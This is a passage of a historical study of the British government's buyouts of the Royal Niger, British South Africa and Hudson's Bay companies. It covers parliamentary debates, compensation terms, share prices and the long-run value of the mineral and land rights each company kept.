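Hicks Beach's first argument for generosity was that the company had risked its whole capital in an unhealthy and little-known region and might have lost every penny. Salisbury repeated this in the Lords, where Hansard records him saying that the shareholders had "risked their money enormously" and deserved a "handsome and sufficient price".

The shareholders had risked less cash than ministers first claimed. St John Brodrick, the junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons on the company's authority that all £493,680 of its capital represented cash. Dillon then cited the first balance sheet, for 1887, which showed that investors had paid in £133,350. The company had issued another £195,000 of shares in exchange for the assets of rival firms, and £115,000 for "goodwill". Hicks Beach conceded that these two issues did not represent cash, but maintained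 that they represented something of value. He was partly right, since a merchant who exchanges his ships and stores for shares also risks losing their value. But he thought the goodwill consisted mainly of early treaties, and the company had already received Niger stock to pay for those.

The gamble had succeeded. The company had paid its shareholders at least 6 per cent every year since the charter. As Dillon said, people who buy shares in a gold mine also risk their money, and they do not ask Parliament for a reward when the mine does well. The treatment of the Imperial British East Africa Company supports him. That company had lost its investors' money, and the government had bought it out a few years earlier for £250,000. William Lawrence, a Liverpool Conservative with an interest in that sale, worked out that the investors had got back about half of what they put in.

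Ministers also argued that the founders had been patriots first and traders second. Dillon replied that the leading founder had asked for a million pounds for minerals nobody had found. Recent historians have tended to agree with Dillon. Ingimundarson (2022), in *Renting out the Empire*, argues from the archives that the directors wanted a charter solely to control the palm oil trade. Riaz (2019), in *Sovereignty Ltd*, likewise treats governing as part of the business model, because the company could not prosper without shutting out competitors. The customs figures fit this view, but Britain did now hold a territory that France or Germany might otherwise have taken.

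Hicks Beach's better argument was that the directors had invested as they did because they believed their rule was permanent. If they had expected to lose the charter, he said, they would have spent no more on government than their trade required, and customs would probably have covered it. This reasoning is plausible, since a ruler who expects to be removed without compensation has little reason to build anything.

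The charter gave the directors no grounds for that belief, since it was revocable at any time, and they seem to have prepared for revocation. James Dalziel, a Liberal, described a circular sent that July to assure shareholders that revocation would not affect the company's legal position. Expecting such a proposal, the directors had made sure that the company's contracts and existence rested on its earlier registration as an ordinary limited company. The circular did not say when they had taken these precautions, so much of the spending may have come first, but by 1899 the directors were not surprised by revocation.

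### The deficit and the share price

In the committee debate Dillon moved to cut the payment from £865,000 to £400,000. The chairman stopped him before he could fully explain the figure, but it is close to the £415,000 cost of the debt and the plant together. He particularly wanted to strike out the £300,000 for past spending, which he considered a "bogus deficit". According to Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*, he argued on third reading that the company could have balanced its administrative account by raising customs duties, but had kept them low to increase its trading profits. Hicks Beach interrupted to say that the Foreign Office had forbidden higher duties.

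That answered the accusation that the company had chosen its deficit, but it didn't fix the problem with the figure. In 1897 the company itself paid £92,971 of the £93,203 collected in import and export duties. A higher tariff would therefore have reduced the deficit and the company's trading profit by almost the same amount. The company would have been no poorer and would have spent just as much on government, but its claim on the British taxpayer would have been smaller.

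The spending was real. For 1898 Labouchere read out £41,137 for the constabulary, £29,527 for steamers, and about £44,000 for subsidies, salaries and other administration. Hicks Beach said that the company had needed extra police and patrol boats to hold the river against French and German explorers, which was work done for Britain. But the steamers also carried the company's goods, and the £29,527 was their cost after deducting what the trading side paid for freight, so if it paid too little, the deficit grew. The Foreign Office had received the administrative accounts every year, and Hicks Beach was satisfied with them, but he declined to answer for the company's balance sheets. On this evidence, "manufactured" is too strong for the deficit, but its size did depend on how the company charged itself for duties and freight.

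O'Connor objected that the company had a profitable trading business and an unprofitable government, and Britain was paying it to keep the business and hand over the government. Labouchere thought the company should be paying Britain. At 5 per cent interest, being permanently free of a £24,000 annual loss is worth £480,000. Hicks Beach replied that governing had lost money but secured the company's monopoly, so the company would now face competitors and its trading profits would fall.

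The accounts don't show clearly whether the lost monopoly was worth more than the saving, but rising share prices suggest that investors expected the company to gain. Labouchere gave the price of its fully paid £10 shares as £10 11s. in July 1897, £15 10s. in July 1898, and between £19 and £21 when he spoke. He said that a buyer normally looks at the price before negotiations began, and that by this standard the company was getting about twice its value.

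Hicks Beach dismissed these prices because the shares were hardly ever traded. A better reason for caution is that the payment probably did not cause the whole increase. About half the rise had happened by July 1898, just after the first treaty with France removed much of the danger of war, and by Dillon's own figures trading profits grew from £68,000 in 1897 to £94,000 in 1898. But the shares kept rising once the terms were known, which suggests that investors did not expect the loss of the monopoly to outweigh the government's money. The company may have been unwilling to sell, but its shareholders do not seem to have lost by the sale.

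This made the monopoly the most awkward part of the government's case. Labouchere said that the company had grossly violated its charter, and that ministers would have been generous merely not to turn it out "neck and crop". Hicks Beach answered that they could not punish a company for using powers that the charter gave it. If the law officers were right, that was a fair reply to anyone who wanted a penalty, but a much weaker reason for compensation. The charter expressly gave no authority for a monopoly, but the company had enjoyed one for twelve years, and Buxton could not see why the public should pay to end it. He thought the price excessive but Dillon's figure too low, and walked out without voting.

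### The vote and the handover

The critics lost by wide margins. The Commons rejected the £400,000 amendment by 143 votes to 57 and passed the bill on third reading by 181 to 81. Many members were relieved to be rid of the company, and Bowles said nobody should haggle over a matter of high policy. Dillon called the price blackmail and warned that the British South Africa Company would use it as a precedent. Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, whose department was about to take over the territory, abstained because he owned shares in the company.

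Parliament borrowed £820,000 of the money, to be repaid over thirty years, and took the other £45,000 from that year's revenue. The government planned to pay the company only some time after revocation, once its new administrator had inspected the lands and confirmed that the company was not keeping more than its share.

The Queen revoked the charter by Letters Patent on 28 December 1899 (The Edinburgh Gazette, 1900), and the company's government ended on 1 January 1900. The Act described the cost as recoverable from the territory, but only from surplus revenue that the Treasury did not let the Colonial Office spend on development. In July 1904 the Chancellor, by then Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons that there had been no surplus yet. He said the exact financial result was "fairly obvious" when a member asked for a report on it (Hansard, 1904).

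## Why did the British South Africa Company come to want its own rule to end?

Nearly twenty years after John Dillon warned that the British South Africa Company would use the Niger payment as a precedent, its directors still wanted to govern. In April 1918 the board's executive committee restated this policy in a secret memorandum, which *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* quotes from a director's papers. The committee wrote that it was in the company's interest to administer its territories "for as long as possible", because no unfriendly government could then obstruct its business or seize its property. Within six months, several directors wrote that they hoped to be rid of the administration soon.

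Between April and October the company had lost its claim to the land of Southern Rhodesia.

### Deficits, and the land that was meant to pay for them

The company's prospectus had told investors not to expect a dividend for two years. *When should we expect a reasonable return on our investment Mr Rhodes?* (Chitofiri, 2021) describes the first annual meeting, in December 1891, where a holder of 1,500 shares asked when the dividends would start and the other shareholders applauded. The vice-chairman, the Duke of Fife, scolded "hasty and impetuous individuals" who expected a fortune within weeks. Shareholders received no dividend until 1924. The shares, which had sold for more than £8 in 1895, had fallen to between £1 10s. and £2 by early 1910.

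Much of the money went on government, which every year cost the company more than it raised in Southern Rhodesia. The company covered these deficits from its own funds.

At first the directors expected to be repaid by gold from a "Second Rand", a goldfield to match the one around Johannesburg. Machingaidze's *Company Rule and Agricultural Development* dates the end of that hope to a financial crisis in 1903–4. The directors then turned to farming. Those who visited the colony in 1907 cut the price of land, offered rebates to settlers who fenced and planted it, and proposed to issue 3 million new shares to pay for development. The company planted citrus and tobacco on its own estates and in 1912 opened a bank to lend to white farmers. Its settlement expert, C. D. Wise, advised it to sell land cheaply to the first arrivals but hold back every other block until prices rose.

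This plan made the deficits bearable. If the company owned the unalienated land, a road it paid for as the government would raise the price of the farms it later sold.

The settlers objected to the company having both roles. In 1902 members of the Legislative Council, the colony's partly elected legislature, argued that if the company owned the land, it should pay tax on it. The company responded by removing land sales from its public accounts, which made the administrative deficit larger. In 1913 it proposed a land scheme that would have recognised it as sole owner, and the elected members protested. The directors could not agree whether to fight for their title in court or try to calm the dispute. While they were still debating this, the Colonial Office announced in January 1914 that it would refer the question of ownership to the Privy Council.

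The shares fell sharply. *The Economist* pointed out that the chairman, Sir Leander Starr Jameson, had based his whole case to dissatisfied shareholders on the value of the land. The magazine thought that without the land, the shareholders' prospects were "dismal" even if the charter continued.

Most of the members whom the settlers elected in 1914 supported company rule, and ministers extended it for another ten years that October. But the supplementary charter of 1915 allowed the colony to have responsible government (a ministry answerable to an elected legislature) sooner if an absolute majority of the Legislative Council asked for it (M. Elaine Lee, *An Analysis of the Rhodesian Referendum*, 1977).

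### The judgment of July 1918

The company gave the Privy Council two main reasons for thinking it owned the land. One was a concession it had bought. In November 1891 Lobengula had granted Edward Lippert, a German financier from Johannesburg, the exclusive right to lay out and grant farms, townships and grazing areas. The company's lawyers argued that Lobengula had no idea of freehold, so when he gave away every right over land that he knew of, he gave away ownership.

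Lord Sumner, who delivered the court's report on 29 July 1918, compared this to a man who can count only to ten and sells ten bullocks. He has not sold his whole herd of several hundred. The judges read the concession as allowing Lippert to allot land to other people in the king's name, but not as giving him any land himself. The company had not followed the concession's terms, since it made grants in its own name and never paid the yearly fee.

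The company's other argument was occupation, since it had priced, sold and granted land for more than twenty years while British officials looked on. The judges did not think this proved much, because a manager acting for the Crown would have done the same things. The Crown could have given the company the land, but the judges refused to infer so large a gift "without a word said or a paper signed".

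The company did much better on its deficits. While it governed, it could keep selling land and repay itself from the proceeds for proper spending on administration, including spending in earlier years. When it stopped governing, the Crown could pay whatever it still owed the company from later land sales or from public funds. In 1898 the company had asked ministers to accept that its deficits would eventually become a public debt of the colony, and they had refused. Sumner regretted that nobody had settled the matter in 1894, when "a single sentence" would have been enough.

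After the judgment, governing was a much worse investment. A pound spent on a road might previously have returned several pounds in land sales, but now the company could recover only that pound, and any further rise in the land's value belonged to the Crown. The company still had its minerals, which good government would make more valuable, but it did not have to provide that government itself.

The directors were surprised that the share price did not fall at once. Investors had apparently already expected to lose the land, and the promise of repayment was worth something. The price rose during the rest of 1918.

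The company then refused to finance further deficits. Lee argues that this turned many settlers who had not cared much about the land against the company, because they felt that if the colony had to live on its own revenue, they might as well run it themselves.

### An interest-free debt

Two weeks after the judgment, the company presented a preliminary claim for almost £8 million. In July 1919 the government appointed Lord Cave, Lord Chalmers and Sir William Peat to check it. Their terms of reference (Hansard, 1919) were to work out what the company would have been owed if its administration had ended on 31 March 1918.

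The Spectator (1921) gives the claim as £7,886,117, plus interest at 5 per cent. Ministers told Parliament that the company wanted interest on each year's deficit from the middle of that year (Hansard, 1920). Some of the deficits were more than twenty years old, so even simple interest would have doubled them.

Dougal Malcolm, a company director, telegraphed from the hearings in September 1919 that the commission's attitude was "exceedingly friendly". Later witnesses were less friendly to the company, and the commissioners looked for land that it had sold too cheaply. They did not want the public to reimburse the company for a deficit it had created by giving away public land.

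In January 1921 the Cave Commission awarded the company £4,435,225, about 56 per cent of its claim, without interest. This sum was not final, because somebody still had to value the land that the company had taken for its own business and deduct that value from the award. In Hansard (1921), Colonel Josiah Wedgwood asks for a genuine valuation instead of the roughly £100,000 that the company had offered.

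The company also could not collect the money yet, because it had agreed with the government that Britain would pay only when company rule ended. Hansard's *British South Africa Company* records that, while the commission was still working, the minister Leo Amery told the Commons he understood nothing was owed at present.

So the company's large claim did not grow while it waited. At 5 per cent, the rate it had asked for, it lost about £222,000 in interest each year. By comparison, its mineral rights earned a net £129,000 in the financial year before the settlement. If it had governed for another ten years and then received the full award, the payment would have been worth only about £2.7 million in 1921. New spending on public works would also have earned no interest. A handwritten draft from that January, probably by Philip Lyttelton Gell, the company's president, contains a complaint that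 the company was spending its shrinking capital "with the certainty of loss".

These figures explain why the company wanted to leave soon, but the terms still mattered to it. In December 1920 Lord Milner, the Colonial Secretary, suggested that responsible government should wait until after the elections of 1924, and offered the colony a development loan of £150,000 a year. Lee found that this made the company willing to stay a little longer. The loan would cover the shortfall, and the delay might give the settlers time to accept joining South Africa, the outcome the company expected to bring it the most money.

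### Talks with London and South Africa

Milner was answering a request from the settlers. In the 1920 election the Responsible Government Association, led by the lawyer Sir Charles Coghlan, had won twelve of the thirteen elected seats by Lee's count, or eleven according to *Europe and Africa*. That May the Legislative Council formally asked for responsible government. Winston Churchill, who replaced Milner in February 1921, appointed a committee under Lord Buxton, which recommended drafting a constitution and putting it to a referendum.

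The company therefore had to negotiate with the Colonial Office over what would happen to its property under a government of its opponents. It was most worried about its mineral rights. In August 1919 the Legislative Council had asked whether these were valid. The British government replied that the Crown had always recognised them, but that "interested parties" were free to challenge them. The company had just lost its land in court, so this reply could not reassure it. Officials at first saw no reason to give the rights special protection, but Churchill was more sympathetic, and the company had obtained that protection by January 1922.

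The Colonial Office was less helpful about the money. Under the draft constitution, Britain would repay the deficits from future sales of the unalienated land rather than in cash, as a minister confirms in Hansard (1923). The company would have had to wait for settlers to buy land it no longer controlled, as the Hudson's Bay Company would have under the Duke of Newcastle's 1864 offer.

The Union of South Africa, a self-governing dominion since 1910, could pay at once. Some directors had considered selling to the future Union in 1908. In 1917, before the land case ended, Baron d'Erlanger, a director, secretly asked the Union government whether it might be interested in buying. He seems to have acted for the executive committee, and most of the board did not learn of his approach until January 1919. The company kept the talks secret because it did not want to appear to have started them.

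Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, wanted Rhodesia but thought the company was asking too much for its minerals. They agreed to leave the minerals with the company, though South Africa intended to acquire them later. In July 1922 they settled on a price of £6,215,000 for the Rhodesian railways, some 65 million acres of land, and public works, buildings, telegraphs and telephones. *South African Union*, a report in the *Taranaki Daily News* that August, adds that the price carried 5 per cent interest from the end of March 1922 to the end of March 1924, the deadline for Rhodesia to join. Two years' simple interest would have brought the total to about £6.84 million, so a higher figure can refer to the same offer.

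The company recommended union to its shareholders at the end of July. It was more discreet in Rhodesia, because its support might do more harm than good there. Malcolm wrote that the company should help the unionists "quietly through the Goldfields", a mining company, and added, "It would not do for us to appear in the matter." Friendly newspapers campaigned for union, and South African businessmen tried to win Coghlan over with the promise of a cabinet post.

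Smuts's offer depended on the consent of Southern Rhodesia's voters, which the company could not sell him. On 27 October 1922 they chose responsible government over union with South Africa. Union received 5,989 votes, or 40.6 per cent. Lee attributes the result to fears of Afrikaner nationalism, poor white immigrants and higher income tax, and to employers' worry that African workers would leave for better-paid jobs in the South African mines. Cussans, in *Whiteness is not enough*, argues that white Rhodesians also saw themselves as different from white South Africans.

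### The settlement of 1923

After the referendum, the company faced the buyer it liked least and a payment that might take decades. It presented a Petition of Right, a way of suing the Crown, to challenge repayment from land sales. William Ormsby-Gore, the junior minister for the colonies, understood that the litigation would take two years.

Britain also wanted to avoid this, because ministers wanted the government they had promised the settlers to control the unalienated land from the beginning. Ormsby-Gore said the land would be "locked up" in a very cumbersome form of administration if it remained the source of the company's repayment. In February 1923 the Colonial Office offered a single cash payment, and by July the two sides had agreed on terms for both Rhodesias. The shareholders accepted them on 24 July and the parties signed on 29 September.

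| | Draft constitution, 1922 | South African offer, 1922 | British settlement, 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | £4,435,225, less deductions for land | £6,215,000, plus interest | £3,750,000, with war advances cancelled |
| Timing | Gradually, from land sales | Directly, if Rhodesia joined | 1 October 1923 |
| Railway interests | Kept | Sold | Kept |
| Minerals in Southern Rhodesia | Kept, with special protection | Kept for the time being | Kept |
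| Northern Rhodesia | Not settled | Not included | Government passed to the Crown; company kept the minerals |

Britain paid the £3.75 million on 1 October 1923, the day Southern Rhodesia received responsible government. The new colony was to borrow £2 million and contribute it towards this sum in return for the public works, buildings and unalienated land. Ormsby-Gore gave the £2 million figure in Hansard (1923) on 23 July. Two days later he said £2.3 million and did not explain the difference, but Buxton and The Spectator (1923) also gave £2 million.

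The government also gave up its claim to £1,953,826 that it had advanced to the company for military spending during the First World War. This was worth less to the company than the full sum, because the company had already paid back £332,695 as interest and ministers had never decided how much of the rest they would try to recover.

The Crown took over the government of Northern Rhodesia on 1 April 1924 and promised up to £50,000 towards the company's last year of administration. The company would also receive half the net revenue from unalienated land in the north-west for forty years. The Crown recognised it as owner of all the territory's minerals, which cost the Treasury nothing at the time but removed a serious risk for the company. In September 1918 one director had warned that the land judgment left the company's rights in Northern Rhodesia in "considerable uncertainty". The minerals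 later provided most of the company's income.

Buxton told the Lords that the company had been "cut to the bone" but was probably wise to agree (Hansard, 1923). The cash was about 85 per cent of the Cave award. At 5 per cent interest, taking it was better than waiting more than about three and a half years for the full award, even without counting any deductions or legal costs.

The South African offer was £2.5 million higher, but that price included the railways. Under the British settlement, the company kept nearly 2 million shares in the Rhodesia Railways Trust. It was also relieved of its war debts and the cost of governing Northern Rhodesia. The referendum therefore cost the company less than £2.5 million, but calculating how much less would require a value for the railways.

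Ormsby-Gore defended the price in the Commons on 25 July, arguing that the company's steady share price showed Britain had paid neither too much nor too little (Hansard, 1923). His argument is not much better than the one ministers made in 1899, when they dismissed the rising price of Niger shares as meaningless. The financial press reported that the market had expected roughly these terms, so the steady price shows only that investors had guessed correctly. The terms could still have been too generous or not generous enough.

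The Spectator's *Financial Notes* (1923) put the shares at 13s. in July 1923 and predicted that the company would do better once it could concentrate on business. The company declared its first dividend in June 1924. The accounts for that dividend ended on 30 September 1923, the day before the government's money arrived, so the company paid it from its own earnings. *Europe and Africa* reports that the company used more than half of the government's £3.75 million to reduce its share capital by a quarter, which in effect returned money to the shareholders.

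The company's share price doubled in the year after its rule ended. Newspapers credited its freedom from administrative duties, but the company was also reporting promising copper discoveries in Northern Rhodesia, and the share price doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Resistance or relief?

Most recent histories say that the company fought to keep its rule. Lee wrote in her 1974 doctoral thesis that the settlers' party replaced the company "in spite of opposition by the company", and standard histories of Zimbabwe by Ian Phimister and Alois Mlambo say much the same. Two earlier historians, J. D. Fage and L. H. Gann, thought the company had become willing to give up governing. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* agrees with them about the years after 1918, and argues that later writers missed how completely the company had changed its mind.

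Chitofiri goes further and argues that directors and shareholders had always regarded administration as a burden that the charter forced on them. The shareholders' complaints support this, but in a secret memorandum of 1918 the directors wrote that governing had been worth its cost for many years because it protected their business.

There is good evidence that the directors changed their minds. In 1919 they told shareholders that they did not want to prolong their rule if the Rhodesians were ready to govern themselves. Their private letters from the previous autumn are consistent with this, which makes it less likely that they said it for show. Most of these letters survive in Gell's papers, because German bombing destroyed much of the company's own archive, and a fuller record might show more disagreement. D'Erlanger's approach to South Africa in 1917 also suggests that some directors had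 begun preparing to leave before the judges ruled.

Lee's 1977 article fits this account better than her earlier sentence does. She writes there that the company had no incentive to go on governing after it lost the land, and that it then tried to delay responsible government so that union could win. The company did oppose the settlers' party until the referendum, but by then it was trying to choose its successor and had already agreed with Smuts on a price for leaving.

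## What did the three buyouts cost in the long run?

Britain paid the British South Africa Company £3.75 million in 1923, the largest of the three up-front payments. In 1963 alone, the company earned more than that from copper royalties in Northern Rhodesia. The Hudson's Bay Company and the successors of the Royal Niger Company also made more from the rights they kept than from the cash paid at the handover.

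| | Hudson's Bay Company | Royal Niger Company | British South Africa Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front payment | £300,000 | £865,000, of which about £705,000 went to the company | £3.75 million |
| Main retained rights | About 7 million acres of land | Half the mineral royalties from part of Northern Nigeria for 99 years | Minerals in both Rhodesias |
| Later income | Land surplus of £7.57 million, 1873–1931 | About £2.88 million, 1900–1946 | £2 million for Southern Rhodesia's minerals in 1933; about £6.4 million in copper royalties in 1963 alone |
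| Who provided that income | People who bought the land | Nigeria's government | Southern Rhodesia's government and the copper mines |
| End of the claim | Land sales ended in 1961 | £1 million from Nigeria, January 1950 | £4 million from Britain and Zambia, October 1964 |

These sums are not adjusted for inflation. A pound bought much less in 1946 than in 1900, and whoever received it in 1946 had also waited forty-six years for it. The companies' gains also differ from the governments' costs. Nigeria paid its royalties out of revenue it could have spent on something else, but when a settler bought one of the Hudson's Bay Company's farms, the company gained and Canada paid nothing.

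### Seven million acres

The Hudson's Bay Company's share of the Fertile Belt, with the land around its posts, came to about 7 million acres, an area slightly smaller than Belgium. Canadian surveyors divided the prairie into townships of thirty-six square miles. The company gave up drawing lots and, as Tough explains, took the same numbered squares in each township. It received one and three-quarter square miles in most townships and two in every fifth, which made nine square miles out of every 180, or exactly a twentieth.

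The company had to wait for surveys before it could sell any land, and by 1884 it had title to only 1.65 million acres. When its fifty years ran out in 1920, much of the Fertile Belt was still unsurveyed, and the two sides did not agree on the final quantity until 1924. They also had to settle the Belt's western boundary, because the terms of 1869 mentioned only "the Rocky Mountains". The government first favoured the foothills, but surveying a line along them would have been expensive, and in 1896 it accepted the company's boundary, the watershed, which enlarged the company's share.

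Until 1879 the company sold almost no land except building lots in Winnipeg. In December 1880 it sold twenty-five of them for an average of $702. Fourteen months later, at the height of a speculative boom, it sold forty-three for more than $8,500 each, and then had trouble collecting the instalments. The late enlargement of its reserve at Upper Fort Garry mattered because the land around its posts made up less than 1 per cent of its acreage but almost a fifth of the value of its sales. In the year to March 1913, lots in Edmonton, another former post, brought in £372,785 in cash, which was more than Canada had paid for Rupert's Land.

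The company was more patient with its farmland. It had not borrowed to acquire the land, so it could hold it through the long depression that lasted until the late 1890s. Buyers typically paid an eighth of the price at once and the rest over seven years at 7 per cent interest. The government was giving away homesteads nearby, but a homesteader had to improve the land before receiving title, and the company set no such condition. Many of its customers already had a farm and wanted the field next door. Between 1894 and 1930 the company sold its land at an average of $11.44 an acre, while the railway companies averaged $9.60. During the wheat boom its average price more than doubled, from $5.81 in May 1905 to $12.21 in September 1906.

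From 1873 to 1931 the Hudson's Bay Company's land department took in £13.24 million and spent £5.67 million, leaving a surplus of £7.57 million, about twenty-five times the up-front payment. The company still had 2.4 million acres, a third of the grant, and its accounts record sales until 1961. By the end of 1883 it had returned £300,000 to shareholders out of land sales. From 1905 to 1922 it paid dividends of 20 to 50 per cent a year, supported largely by land sales.

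Some of the surplus came from interest on the company's loans to its customers, not from the price of land. The department spent £4.56 million on local taxes, four-fifths of its total spending, so the new prairie municipalities recovered part of the land's value. The surplus eventually passed the £5 million that some investors had hoped to get for the territory in the 1860s, but few of those investors can still have been alive by then.

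The grant's cost to Canada is harder to estimate. The government offered settlers nearly half the surveyed townships for free, and it might have given away much of the company's share too, had it kept that land. If so, the Treasury in Ottawa lost little, and the cost fell mainly on farmers who paid $11 an acre for land they might otherwise have had for nothing.

The company continued as a chain of department stores for more than sixty years after its land was gone. In March 2025 it filed for protection from its creditors, and it closed all its stores. That December an Ontario judge let it sell its 1670 charter for 18 million Canadian dollars to help repay its debts, according to Global News' *$18-million sale of HBC charter to Thomsons, Westons approved by court* (2025). The buyers were holding companies of two of Canada's richest families, who had promised to donate the charter to three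 museums and the Archives of Manitoba. *Public asked to shape future of Hudson's Bay royal charter* (Deschamps, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the four institutions began consulting the public, starting with Indigenous people, on access to the charter and education about it.

### Half the royalties on Nigerian tin

The Royal Niger Company's successors collected their half of the mining revenue without having to survey, advertise or sell anything. The money went to Nigerian Properties, Limited. The old trading business had passed to the United Africa Company, part of the Unilever group.

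In October 1942 Arthur Creech Jones, a Labour MP, asked how much Nigeria was paying and what services it got in return. Harold Macmillan, then a junior colonial minister, replied that the payments had risen from £96,388 in 1938–39 to an estimated £228,000 in 1942–43 because of the royalty on tin (Hansard 1942). He explained how the company had acquired its claim but did not mention any services. By July 1948 Creech Jones was Colonial Secretary and had to answer a similar question himself. He said Nigeria had paid £173,099 in 1946 and about £2,880,000 since 1900 (Hansard 1948).

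To compare that total with the £865,000 of 1899, one has to allow for the delay. The present value of a series of payments is the sum that would produce them if somebody invested it at the start at a given rate of interest. At 3 per cent, roughly what the British government paid to borrow in 1900, a pound due in one year is worth £1 ÷ 1.03 now, a pound due in two years is worth £1 ÷ 1.03², and so on. Spread evenly over 46 years, £2.88 million comes to about £62,600 a year. Adding up the 46 discounted payments gives:

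£62,600 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁴⁶) ÷ 0.03 ≈ £1.55 million

So an even stream of royalties would have been worth about £1.55 million in 1900, nearly twice the up-front payment.

The true figure is lower because the payments rose in later years, and discounting shrinks late payments the most. The five years that Macmillan listed, together with 1945 and 1946, account for about £1.12 million, nearly two-fifths of the total, although some of these figures are official estimates. The £173,099 for 1946 is worth about £44,000 when discounted to 1900.

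The interest rate also matters, because an investor in 1900 would have wanted more than 3 per cent for a share in minerals that nobody had found. At 6 per cent, the payments would have been worth only about £970,000, even if spread evenly. That is close to Sir George Goldie's old valuation of £1 million, though he cannot have known about the tin.

British taxpayers had provided the £865,000, but the royalties came out of Nigeria's revenue. In May 1946 the Colonial Secretary, George Hall, told the Commons that the British government of the day had "unconditionally guaranteed" the payments for ninety-nine years from 1 January 1900. He said he was considering the problem but promised no change (Hansard, 1946).

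The change came in January 1950, when Nigeria's government bought out the company's half share for £1 million, with 49 years still to run. Hansard (1950) records that the Finance Committee of the Nigerian Legislative Council approved the agreement. (At 3 per cent, this final payment adds about £228,000 to the value of the whole claim in 1900.)

The price was less than six times the payment for 1946. If the royalties had stayed at that level until the end of 1998, Nigeria would have paid about £8.5 million more. The company probably accepted this price for a 49-year claim because it expected the income to fall or the claim to fail. Tin deposits run out, and the company had reason to doubt that a self-governing Nigeria would honour a bargain that ministers in London had made in 1899.

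### Copper

The British South Africa Company kept its mineral rights in Southern Rhodesia until 1933, when the colony's government bought them for £2 million. The settlers had already contributed £2 million to the 1923 settlement, so over ten years they paid £4 million for the land, public works and minerals. Britain and Zambia later paid the same amount between them for the mineral rights of Northern Rhodesia alone.

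Northern Rhodesia proved far more valuable. The company granted concessions to mining companies there and collected a royalty on their output, but ran no mines itself. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* dates the start of large royalties to the late 1920s and the 1930s, when mining companies developed the Copperbelt near the border with the Belgian Congo. For more than forty years after company rule ended, the company's shares produced a very high return even after inflation.

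The company's half share of land revenue in the north-west also drew criticism. In 1932, when the government was planning a new capital in that area, at Lusaka, an MP complained that land worth no more than open prairie would rise greatly in value once the public had paid for a city, to which the company would contribute nothing directly. He asked whether the government would recover a fair share of the profit. The Colonial Secretary, Sir Philip Cunliffe-Lister, referred him to the 1923 agreement (Hansard, 1932).

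Settlers in Northern Rhodesia wanted the copper royalties for their own government. Ngoma (2024), in *Disentangling Empire and Decolonisation*, a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, finds that the company negotiated because it was threatened with expropriation and heavy taxation. Under the terms recorded in Hansard's *Northern Rhodesia Mineral Rights* (1949), the company would keep its mineral rights for 37 years from 1 October 1949 and pay the territory's government 20 per cent of its net revenue from them. The rights would then pass to the government.

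Under this bargain, the company gave up a fifth of its income and everything after 1986. But its position improved in one respect, because Britain agreed to guarantee the rights until then, even though British officials had good reason to doubt that they were valid.

Rönnbäck and Ngoma (2025), in *Regulatory capture in the British Empire*, describe this as a case of a regulator coming to serve the business it is supposed to control. They report in their summary for the African Economic History Network that officials privately called the British South Africa Company's claims "dubious", because it could not show a treaty with the rulers of some of the land, including parts of the Copperbelt. The government helped to legitimise the claims anyway. Revoking them would have embarrassed both the company and Britain, and might have encouraged challenges to land seizures elsewhere in the empire. It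 would also have threatened the mining companies, which had invested vast sums on the assumption that the company had valid rights to grant them.

That last reason complicates the charge of capture, because even a government with no sympathy for the company might have hesitated to unsettle the ownership of a whole copper industry. But it could have protected the mines without protecting the royalty owner, for example by taking over the royalties and confirming the miners' concessions. Zambia did much the same in 1964.

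Shortly before independence, Time reported that the royalties had provided $18 million (about £6.4 million at the time) of the company's $22 million in net earnings the previous year. In April 1964 the Labour MP Fenner Brockway put the company's takings at £10 million a year, which may have included money it had to pay in tax or share with the government. Duncan Sandys, the minister responsible, deplored Brockway's "very exaggerated language" but gave no other figure (Hansard (1964)).

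The company had expected to collect up to $740 million, or about £264 million, before its rights ended in 1986. That was optimistic, since it would have required an average of £12 million a year, nearly twice the company's recent net income. In the negotiations over independence, the company asked for £43 million. Northern Rhodesia's finance minister, Arthur Wina, threatened to cancel the rights without an agreement after independence.

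Northern Rhodesia published its case against the company in September 1964. The reprint in *Northern Rhodesia (Zambia) White Paper on British South Africa Company's Claims* (1964) adds that the company reached an agreement with the British and Northern Rhodesian governments in Lusaka on 23 October. Zambia became independent a few hours later. The company received £2 million from Britain and £2 million from Zambia, and the mineral rights passed to Zambia's president. Hansard (1964) describes both payments as *ex gratia*, meaning neither government admitted owing the company anything. Zambia also agreed not to tax the money.

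The company gave up twenty-two years of royalties for less than one year's income. Zambia would recover its £2 million within months from the royalties it now collected itself. Britain received no minerals for its £2 million, and its taxpayers were still paying for the settlement that had ended company rule forty-one years earlier. Ministers planned to ask Parliament for the money that winter, or to use an emergency fund if they had to pay the company sooner (Hansard, 1964).

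### Why the rights looked cheap

Nobody could have calculated the value of these rights at the time of the handovers. In 1869 the prairies had no railway, hardly any surveys and no real market in land. Tough cites the historian John Galbraith, who thought nobody then would have been optimistic enough to predict what the land would bring in. In 1923 the British South Africa Company's accounts listed its mineral rights, concessions and land at £5.14 million, which was what they had cost rather than an estimate of what they might produce.

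Mineral rights are easy to underprice because they are usually worth very little but occasionally worth a fortune. Uncertainty alone would not have this effect, since people can overestimate an unknown asset as easily as they underestimate it. Suppose a territory has a one in ten chance of containing £20 million worth of minerals, and otherwise contains none. The rights will probably prove worthless, but on average they are worth £2 million. A minister who plans for the most likely outcome will give them away to save £100,000 in cash. The company has little to lose by accepting, since it does not have to mine.

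Ministers also had a political reason to prefer paying in royalties and land, which spared their own budgets. Later governments and settlers bore the cost, and most of them had no part in the negotiations. A chancellor who gave up a larger share of Nigerian tin royalties in return for a smaller cash payment saved his own taxpayers money, even if the total cost was higher.

The ordinary work of government then raised the value of the rights the companies had kept. Canada surveyed the prairie and helped to pay for the railway across it, and Northern Rhodesia built its capital at Lusaka. The companies had once had to pay for such things themselves. After 1924, the British South Africa Company still owned the minerals in Northern Rhodesia but no longer had to pay for the police there.

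Peter Slinn argued in 1971 that the British government did not appreciate the value of the Northern Rhodesian minerals it was giving away. Rönnbäck and Ngoma answer that it was fully aware of their value. However, their study begins in 1923, and they say that officials learned "in time" how weak the company's claims were. This is good evidence against the government of the 1930s and 1940s, which defended the company's mineral rights when copper was already producing large royalties, but weaker evidence about the ministers who recognised those rights in 1923, before most of the important discoveries.

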